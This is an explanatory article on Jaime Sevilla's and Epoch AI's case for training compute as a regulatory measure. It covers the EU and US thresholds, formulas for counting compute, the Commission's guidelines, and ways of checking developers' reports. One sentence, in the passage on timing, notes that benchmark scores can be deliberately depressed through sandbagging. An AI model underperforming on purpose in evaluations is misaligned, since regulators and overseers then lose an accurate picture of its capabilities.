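# Jaime Sevilla on training compute as a measure for AI governance

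## Why Sevilla uses training compute, and which laws rely on it

Jaime Sevilla is the co-founder and chief executive of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies how artificial intelligence is developing and keeps a database of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, for notable AI models. Epoch AI's staff page *Jaime Sevilla* lists a background in mathematics and computer science and a research focus on technological forecasting. Since 2023, Sevilla has argued that governments can use training compute to decide which AI models deserve special scrutiny, and has co-written two studies on the subject for the European Commission. The European Union, California and New York now have laws that set training compute thresholds for this purpose.

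### FLOP, pre-training and post-training

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. It is a count, not a speed, which engineers write as FLOP/s. The counts are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. *Please Report Your Compute* (Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the Perceptron, a pioneering neural network from 1958, at 7 × 10^5 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4 at up to 3 × 10^25, a difference of almost twenty factors of ten.

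Developers of language models use this computation in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the errors. Post-training then refines the model, for instance with examples of good answers, human ratings, or practice at reasoning through long problems. Pre-training has traditionally used nearly all of the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that for Meta's Llama 3 405B, a large 2024 model, fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1% to a pre-training run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, it puts the post-training share at roughly 20%. The EU AI Act covers both stages with the term "cumulative compute", which includes activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment.

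### The case for compute

Testing gives the most direct evidence of what a model can do, but it can't begin until the model exists, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model reaches the public. In a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, Erben and colleagues recommend training compute as a first filter because it tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it, and it follows cost, so the rules fall on the developers with the most money. They judge that the alternatives do worse on these counts.

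The case for using training compute depends mostly on its link with capability. Researchers have found by experiment that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and compute increase, and they call these regularities scaling laws. Erben and colleagues also reproduce an Epoch plot of 231 language models, which shows each model's log-perplexity against its training compute and publication date. Log-perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when a model assigns more probability to the text that actually came next. Models trained with more compute had clearly lower log-perplexity.

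Training compute is weaker evidence of dangerous capabilities than of how well a model predicts text. Erben and colleagues report that compute helps predict performance averaged over many tasks, though the correlation is weak once post-training is included, and that it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This matters because regulators often worry about quite specific harms. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons as an example. Regulators can therefore use a high compute figure as decent evidence that a model is generally capable, and so decide which models to examine first, but it is poor evidence that a model has a particular dangerous skill.

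The link between compute and capability also shifts over time, because methods improve. In Filan's 2024 podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla estimated that language model developers needed only about a third of the compute each year to match the previous year's performance. He gave the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The engineer Andrej Karpathy guessed that its original training had cost around $100,000, and he had just trained an equivalent for about $700. Erben and colleagues argue that compute is still a useful measure because developers have tended to put such savings into larger models, so the biggest training runs still produce the most capable models of their day. This supports using compute to find the current leaders, as they recommend, but not to catch every model with a given level of ability. They also accept that the correlation has weakened as post-training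 has grown.

The argument from timing seems stronger. A developer has to reserve chips, money and weeks of cluster time before a large run begins, so it already knows roughly how many operations the run will take. Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI capability, are available only after training, and a developer can deliberately make a model underperform on them, which is called sandbagging. Early notice gives the regulator time to prepare, though Erben and colleagues concede that it is of little use for judging risk, because there is no model to examine before training.

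Outsiders could check training compute because a cloud company renting out chips can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. So far this is mostly a possibility, and the same authors say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives legal authority to obtain such records. They add that the measure is hard to game. Under present training methods, a developer that uses less compute to stay below a threshold ends up with a weaker model than it could otherwise have built.

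Cost is the reason most likely to matter to small companies, since a high enough threshold exempts them without the law having to define what a small company is. The European Commission, citing Epoch's work, estimated that training a model with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, costs tens of millions of euros, while Erben and colleagues, citing other research, give about $7 million. Their report also notes that nobody has settled which expenses to include, such as staff or failed experiments, which is part of why they prefer to count operations rather than dollars. A hobbyist could afford neither sum, but a venture-backed start-up could easily afford $7 million. The price of a given amount of computation also keeps falling, by a factor of about 1.35 a year on the report's figures, so more companies will be able to afford to cross a fixed threshold over time.

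### How fast training compute grows

According to Epoch's data, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Sevilla told Filan that it was growing about fourfold a year, and that the compute of frontier models was growing at a similar rate. At four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs become ten times larger every 17 to 20 months.

Better chips explain only part of this growth. Sevilla estimated that training hardware had become about 35% more efficient each year over the previous decade, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Developers had also trained models for longer and switched to less precise number formats, which chips process faster. Sevilla thought the largest factor was that companies were willing to spend far more. Erben and colleagues likewise find that the number of chips has become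 the main source of growth in recent years.

A compute threshold that covers one or two models when a parliament debates it can cover dozens by the time authorities start to enforce it, even if developers only follow the existing trend.

### From a database to advice for the Commission

Sevilla came to regulation through collecting data on AI models. Sevilla told Filan that discussion of AI progress was frustratingly vague before Epoch existed, so Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos, now a colleague at Epoch, began recording the size and resources of the models in about a hundred important papers. Epoch has continued the project, much of which is detective work because developers seldom publish the figures.

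In *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu complained that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated its training compute unambiguously. They wanted the numbers mostly for scientific reasons, so that other researchers could reproduce the work, separate the effect of better ideas from the effect of larger budgets, and see who could still afford to compete. But they also saw a use in regulation. They wrote that capabilities and risks are difficult to assess, especially before training, whereas compute is "a legible lever for external and internal regulation". They suggested that policies might require special review and safety assurance for models above a compute threshold, but did not propose a number.

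In the 2024 interview, Sevilla made a narrower plea, for disclosure. Sevilla was "a bit sad" that the leading laboratories had become more reluctant to share details. Sevilla granted that the information helps competitors, but thought the world would be better off, given the stakes, knowing how many resources it takes to reach a given level of capability.

After EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre began an internal study of the Act's parts on general-purpose models, with two outside experts. Sevilla wrote the resulting 2024 report with José Hernández-Orallo, Emilia Gómez and David Fernández-Llorca. They presented preliminary findings on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and concluded that the subject needed more scientific work. The Centre therefore assembled a pool of 15 external experts, who worked from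 September 2024 to June 2025 and produced six reports. One of these was *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Sevilla, which the EU published in October 2025. The report does not represent the Commission's position. According to a note at the front, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim, so individual recommendations may not reflect Sevilla's personal view.

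### The European line at 10^25

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies some general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as models "with systemic risk". Training compute is one basis for this classification. If a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

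According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a provider can rebut the presumption by demonstrating, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. This power strengthens the argument for compute because the threshold does not have to cover every such model. Erben and colleagues rely on it when they answer critics who point to small but capable models.

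A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Act excuses open-source developers from some of the ordinary paperwork, but not from these duties.

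These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

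The threshold has proved harder to change than the law's drafters may have expected. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when technological change makes this necessary, and the Commission can do so by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission was preparing in July 2025 to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. That October, the Joint Research Centre report recommended 10^26. But Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, and that tens of models were expected to pass the existing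 threshold within months.

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, attributes that reform to other difficulties, such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, the Commission appears to have left the threshold at 10^25.

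### The American line at 10^26

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and to include the results of safety tests. A model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been above the European threshold but below the American one. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which fits the point that total compute is a poor guide to specific dangers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the only federal rule of this kind.

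State legislatures kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, paired the same threshold with a compute cost above $100 million, but later amendments brought it closer to California's law. Both states added a financial test to the compute threshold, whereas the EU uses compute alone. California also counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and other material changes after the original training run, so a company near the threshold has to know which operations to include.

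## Calculating how much compute a model used

The EU AI Act sets its threshold in operations but only roughly indicates which operations developers should count. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text at the front of the law, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Developers use many other methods, and new ones appear every year. In their report, Erben and colleagues therefore proposed a general test for what to count and set out two formulas for counting it.

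### Which operations count

A developer counts only computation that directly updates the final model's weights (also called parameters) or creates inputs for those updates that depend on the model's current state. Ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning meet the first criterion. The second covers work that does not change the weights itself but produces training material so specific to one model that it would be of little use for training another.

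AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question is needed. For each move, the program searched possible continuations to improve on its neural network's first suggestion, then trained the network on the result. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A developer who counted only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the computation. The positions were valuable because they suited the network's ability at the time, so the authors count the search.

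AlphaGo Zero only played Go, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models would not apply to it. But developers of language models have begun to use similar methods, in which a model produces its own attempts at a problem and learns from the results. The authors count this kind of training too, though they admit they know little about how companies do it.

The second example is Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, which published its training recipe. In one late stage, the developers trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. They collected answers to prompts, some from other models and some from the model itself. They then used a strong model to grade the answers and paired good ones with worse ones. Finally, they calculated the probability that a frozen copy of the model would give each answer, and used these probabilities as a reference during training.

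Erben and colleagues leave out the computation used to produce the prompts, answers and grades, because other developers could reuse them. They count the training itself and the frozen copy's calculations, which are useless for any other model. Together these take about eight operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The model's earlier training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80,000 times as much, so this stage makes no practical difference to the count.

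The distinction between reusable and model-specific material seems slight here. Some of the graded answers came from the model itself and so depended on its current state, yet the paper classes them as reusable. A developer could argue that the solutions a model writes during reasoning training are reusable too, and those involve far more compute.

The authors exclude discarded experiments, such as small runs to try out an idea, because they think these add to general knowledge rather than to one model's abilities. This makes the accounting easier, but the final figure can be well below the compute a company used to develop the model.

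Counting compute is harder when a developer builds a model from other models. Suppose a company trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and uses them as the starting point for a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of its sub-networks for each token. The ten models total 10^26 FLOP, but the largest used only 10^25, which does not exceed the EU threshold. The authors favour using the largest figure because they expect the combined model to draw mostly on abilities that the ten models already have. They accept that developers could hide compute this way, and say regulators may need to switch to the sum if that happens.

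They instead recommend a sum when a developer merges specialised models into a single set of weights, counting any shared base model once and adding the separate training of each specialised version. They don't fully explain why one kind of combination calls for a maximum and the other for a sum.

### The two formulas

Researchers can make a rough guess at a model's training compute from its test scores, but a developer with its own records has two better methods. One starts from the hardware:

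training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform close to 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Under this method, every operation counts equally whatever its format, because precision makes little difference to a model's capability for the same total number of operations. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves, is typically between 20% and 60% for language models. Chips spend the rest of the time waiting for data to move through memory or for earlier calculations to finish.

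The other method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, two to carry the error signal back through the network and two to calculate how the parameter should change. If a developer freezes part of a model during later training, the last two operations are unnecessary for the frozen parameters, so their 6 becomes a 4. Only active parameters count, so in a mixture of experts the developer ignores the sub-networks that a token does not pass through.

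Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active. The authors' figure for it, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This formula ignores some of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a passage. That computation grows with the length of the passage. Meta trained the model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on passages of 131,000. A detailed calculation that accounts for attention at these lengths gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula is only about 6% too low. The paper recommends the simple formula unless its result differs a lot from the hardware estimate.

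For the hardware estimate, they report that Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. Assume, purely for illustration, that training lasted 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

16,384 × 10^15 × (6.05 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^25

The two methods then agree closely, but the hardware-based estimate depends heavily on utilisation. At 20% utilisation, the same cluster would have performed 2.0 × 10^25 operations in that time, and at 60% about 5.9 × 10^25. Developers can measure their own utilisation, but outsiders usually have to guess it.

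Compute is harder to calculate for unusual designs. BitNet, an experimental type of model, stores its weights in about one bit each and replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for such models. They get this number by dividing 6 by the roughly 38-fold energy saving, but energy is not a count of operations. The suggestion also seems to conflict with their advice to count all operations equally regardless of precision.

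### Why the authors want both estimates

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both a hardware estimate and a parameter-based estimate, so that each can be checked against the other. The hardware estimate normally includes everything that ran on the chips, so it gives an upper limit. The parameter-based estimate includes only the training stages that the developer lists. If the hardware estimate is much higher, the developer may have left something out.

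The two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models in Epoch's database. In an earlier study, from 2022, Sevilla and others found differences of up to a factor of two.

The authors recommend the hardware method for regulators that rely mainly on one method. It is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about a company's secrets, since developers tend to guard a model's design and dataset size more closely than their chip usage. Its main weakness is that it cannot separate tasks running on the same chips, so the authors advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques from the definition of cumulative compute. Yet their own test excludes several, so a developer applying it would have to run those tasks on separate chips or estimate their share some other way. The hardware method also misses work done on other companies' hardware, such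 as answers bought from a closed model.

They also propose an allowance for minor operations, which a developer would not have to track in detail as long as they add up to less than 20% of total training compute. The regulator could still ask for a particular technique to be counted. They arrived at 20% by rounding up the error of about 18% that they expect to remain after averaging the two estimates. They argue that errors of this size matter little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. That is true for most models, but not for one just below a threshold. The allowance might also cover more than minor operations, since all of DeepSeek-R1's post-training was about that size.

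The report is inconsistent about how to average the two estimates. The main text uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The annex, offered as model guidance for regulators, uses the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The harmonic mean is lower than the geometric mean unless the two estimates are equal.

Suppose a developer's estimates are 0.72 × 10^25 and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of two apart. The geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 0.96 × 10^25, so the model is above the EU threshold by the main text's method and below it by the annex's. The two averages differ by only about 6% even with estimates this far apart, so few models would be affected. But a company whose model is just above the threshold by the main text's method would have a reason to prefer the annex's.

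### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has generated. Developers use compute to train the model that generates the data, to run that model, and to train a new model on its output. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute used to train the new model.

Their main reason is that a developer can store the data and reuse it for other models, much like a dataset written by people. They also think the rules should not treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. They add that the other two amounts of compute are often impossible to establish. A developer might generate 100 answers and keep only the best one, and it is unclear whether the other 99 should count. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 different models, many of them from companies that do not disclose their compute.

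However, Recital 111 names synthetic data generation as something to include. The authors acknowledge this but keep their recommendation. Their practical objections are convincing for data that a developer has bought or downloaded, but weaker for data it generates on its own chips, because it can look up how much compute it used. As AlphaGo Zero shows, generating the training material can take hundreds of times more compute than training on it.

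### What the Commission decided

The European Commission settled most of these questions in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. It had input from the same pool of experts but did not always follow the recommendations of Erben and colleagues. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

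For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. In principle, a developer could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, but competitors could then use the data too.

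The Commission's approach to merged models is closer to adding up their training compute. Developers must include the compute used to train any weights they combine or build on, so the ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would apparently count as 10^26 FLOP when merged.

In distillation, where one model learns to imitate another, developers do not have to count the compute used to train the original. Erben and colleagues similarly would count only the compute that the original model uses during the new model's training. A small model can therefore stay far below the threshold even if it learned from a very large one.

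The Commission also excludes safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, exploratory research, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during post-training.

The Commission did not adopt the proposal for two estimates. A developer can use either formula, or any other method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions. This avoids the question of how to average the two figures, but it means a developer near the threshold can report a figure below it when the true one is above it. For example, a developer that reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would be within the margin even if the true figure were 1.17 × 10^25. The margin would not cover the developer in the earlier example, because its two estimates are too far apart to both be within 30% of the true figure.

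The Commission uses a second, much lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. For models without systemic risk, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so the same model can have two different totals.

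The guidelines also cover models that change after their first training run. If the original developer keeps training a model, the Commission treats it as the same model and adds the new compute to the old, so a model can cross the threshold after release. If another company modifies the model, that company generally becomes responsible for the modified version only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

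A company that cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model has to use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few companies to reach the limit at present, but more to do so as they use more compute to modify models.

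## Finding the models above a threshold and checking what developers report

If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the EU threshold, the Commission has to find the model by other means. But developers of the largest models rarely publish enough for an outsider to apply either of the two formulas directly. Epoch AI's staff, under Sevilla's direction, have worked with the same lack of information for years, and their results show roughly what a regulator could learn from public information alone.

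### How Epoch finds large models

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed the models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. Staff reviewed all recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware to train at that scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They looked more briefly at other developers already in the database. This wider search mattered because five of the listed models came from Anthropic, which was not one of the seven.

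To find lesser-known developers, the staff searched benchmarks and leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models they placed at or above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For Chinese models, they used two China-focused leaderboards and a lower cutoff. They also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

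Epoch found 33 models above the threshold. It counted a base model and its variants as one model, so the many fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B don't add to the total. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out.

The evidence for the 33 models was uneven. Epoch graded nine as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative, and gave no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It relied on a developer's announced total in FLOP only for Inflection-2. Epoch included OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because it was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had enough hardware.

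Video models were even harder to assess because they have no standard benchmarks. Epoch placed OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 above the threshold partly because they produced better video than Meta's Movie Gen, which it thought was slightly below 10^25 FLOP. But a later Epoch table of notable models lists Movie Gen's video model at only 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If that figure is right, outperforming Movie Gen is much weaker evidence of exceeding 10^25.

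The last entry in that table dates from September 2025. The table lists 23 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, including three above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The total is 23 rather than 33 mainly because the table leaves out models without a compute figure. Epoch had also revised some estimates. It raised GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26, above the American threshold, and lowered Inflection-2.5 from 1.0 × 10^25 to 8.0 × 10^24, just below the European one.

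Neither list gives a count for late 2026. Epoch AI runs an automated search every week and usually adds major models within two weeks of release, but it often cannot tell how much compute they used. Its data summary, which dates from July 2026 or later because it links to a poll from that month, still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That entry may be out of date. However, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows the compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year, so some developer has probably trained a larger model without publishing enough for Epoch AI to estimate its compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two inputs to the parameter-based formula.

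Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, explains how far to trust the figures. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The documentation uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time. Applying the factor of 31 to Epoch's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. Even a model with a confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 could be below the EU threshold.

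### Estimating compute from test scores

When a developer discloses neither its hardware nor its model's size, Epoch can estimate the model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch collects scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, for models with known training compute. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute. It then uses each curve to estimate compute from the score of the model in question, and takes the median of these estimates.

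The curves are sigmoids, which are S-shaped: scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off as models approach full marks. In its simplest form, with s for the score as a fraction of full marks and C for compute, such a curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log C − b)))

Here a sets how steep the curve is, and b is the value of log C at which a model scores half marks. Solving for compute gives

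log C = b + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

The second equation shows why the method becomes unreliable near the top of a benchmark. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41/a to the estimate of log C, while going from 95% to 98% adds 0.95/a. A three-point difference near the top, which a few badly worded questions could cause, therefore changes the estimate more than a ten-point difference in the middle does. Taking the median of many benchmarks reduces this problem.

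Newer models also tend to score higher for the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overstate how much compute newer ones used. Epoch therefore fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later release, because it expected the result to be too high.

To test the method, Epoch removed a model with known compute from the data, fitted the curves to the rest, and compared the resulting estimate with the true figure. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. When Epoch removed the whole Llama 3 family, the estimate for a model that had used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was 2.0 × 10^25, also above the threshold.

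With errors this large, an estimate has to be above about 5 × 10^25 or below about 2 × 10^24 to place a model on one side of the EU threshold with much confidence. Epoch's estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, made with this method, were between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25. These estimates are good enough to decide which developers to question, but they would be weak evidence against a developer that had reported 8 × 10^24.

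Epoch did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which raises their scores but uses extra compute for each question. Using a curve fitted to ordinary models would wrongly attribute that improvement to training. According to Epoch's dashboard, the best capability scores have risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared in September 2024 as they have among other models. The method is therefore poorly suited to many of the models that a regulator would most want to check.

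### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP, counting only new training runs. For each year, Epoch first estimated the compute of the largest run from spending on its computing cluster, performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models' compute would be distributed relative to the largest run's roughly as it had been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many models had more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it sampled the number of models it expected developers to publish that year from this distribution and counted those above the threshold.

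If past trends continued, about 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Epoch also modelled a conservative scenario, in which disappointing progress leads investors to stop increasing their spending, and an aggressive one, in which investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

| Scenario | Cost of largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models published in 2030 | Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
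|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

Epoch first assumed even more spending in the median and aggressive scenarios, but lowered its estimates after finding that the training runs would need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which came out of a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, separately forecast how many models would be released by the end of 2028. Its 90% intervals were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Smooth growth between Epoch's figures for 2027 and 2030 would put about 120 models above 10^26 at the start of 2029. That is well above the paper's median but inside its interval, so the two forecasts are compatible, although Epoch's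 number is higher even though it counts only notable models.

Erben and colleagues were far less certain. Their projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for a regulator to plan its staffing around.

In public data, the number of models above 10^26 has grown more slowly than in Epoch's median projection. The public count was three by September 2025, so developers would have had to release about seven more by the end of the year to match the projection. Frontier compute has grown slightly faster than the 4.6-fold a year that Epoch assumed. A possible cause is that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, as Stanford HAI found, whereas Epoch's median scenario had the number growing by 18% a year. Another possible cause is that companies were reportedly getting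 too little in return for ever larger pre-training runs, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes this but argues that the race to scale up is not over. The true count may also be closer to the projection than the public one, since Epoch had no compute figure for models as prominent as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When a developer should notify

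A developer's two weeks for notifying the Commission can start before training does, so it matters when the company can be said to know that its model will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues describe how a company's estimate of training compute improves over time. Three to twelve months before training, while planning its infrastructure, the company has only a rough idea of the model's size. It designs the model one to three months before training, and two to six weeks before, it runs small experiments to see how performance changes with scale. By the time it commits chips to the final pre-training run, it can estimate the total compute with high confidence. It knows the exact amount only when training ends, typically two to six months after it starts.

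The authors want developers to give notice when they commit the chips, but the report gives three different timings for that commitment. The main chapter puts it days to two weeks before training, while the summary puts it one to three weeks before in one place and three to four in another. Under the two-week allowance, a company that commits its chips four weeks ahead has to give notice before training starts, while one that commits them a week ahead could wait until a week into the run.

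The first notification would include the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the expected length of the training run, and the method used to estimate compute. The developer would send more detail after training and again when the model is final. To rebut the presumption of systemic risk at the first stage, a developer could compare the planned design with existing models.

This timetable depends on a training run having a clear beginning, but some developers may start updating their models continuously. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. If one company does extensive post-training on another's model, it should give notice once it is reasonably certain that the combined training compute will exceed the threshold.

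### Checking the reports

A developer could evade the rules by understating a model's compute or by not declaring the model at all. Comparing a hardware estimate with a parameter-based one can help detect only understatement. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten, well beyond the usual disagreement between the two methods, as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could add a third estimate based on energy use, which developers also have to document. It already has the power to request the information, so this is the easiest check to introduce. But all the figures come from the developer, so a company that understated its chip usage and training data by the same factor would pass.

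Test scores can be used to check reported compute without relying on the developer's records. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Given the errors in Epoch's test, only a large understatement of compute would be noticeable. A model might also perform unusually well because its developer had found a better training method or used distillation.

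Cloud companies have more direct evidence. For billing and monitoring, they record how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough probably carried out a large training run. A regulator could use these records to apply the hardware formula itself and get an upper limit on the compute. The records could expose a false report even if its figures were consistent with each other. They are less useful when the developer and the cloud company are part of the same business, or when a developer splits a run among several providers so that none of them sees the total.

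To find undeclared models, regulators could require cloud companies to identify customers with access to more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks must identify their clients under money-laundering rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order included a basic version of this requirement for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Such a rule would show who could train a large model, but the regulator would still need to find out whether they had.

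The main legal obstacle to both measures is that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or get help from other governments, especially the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud company for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. Honest developers seem more likely to do this than the developers a regulator has most reason to check.

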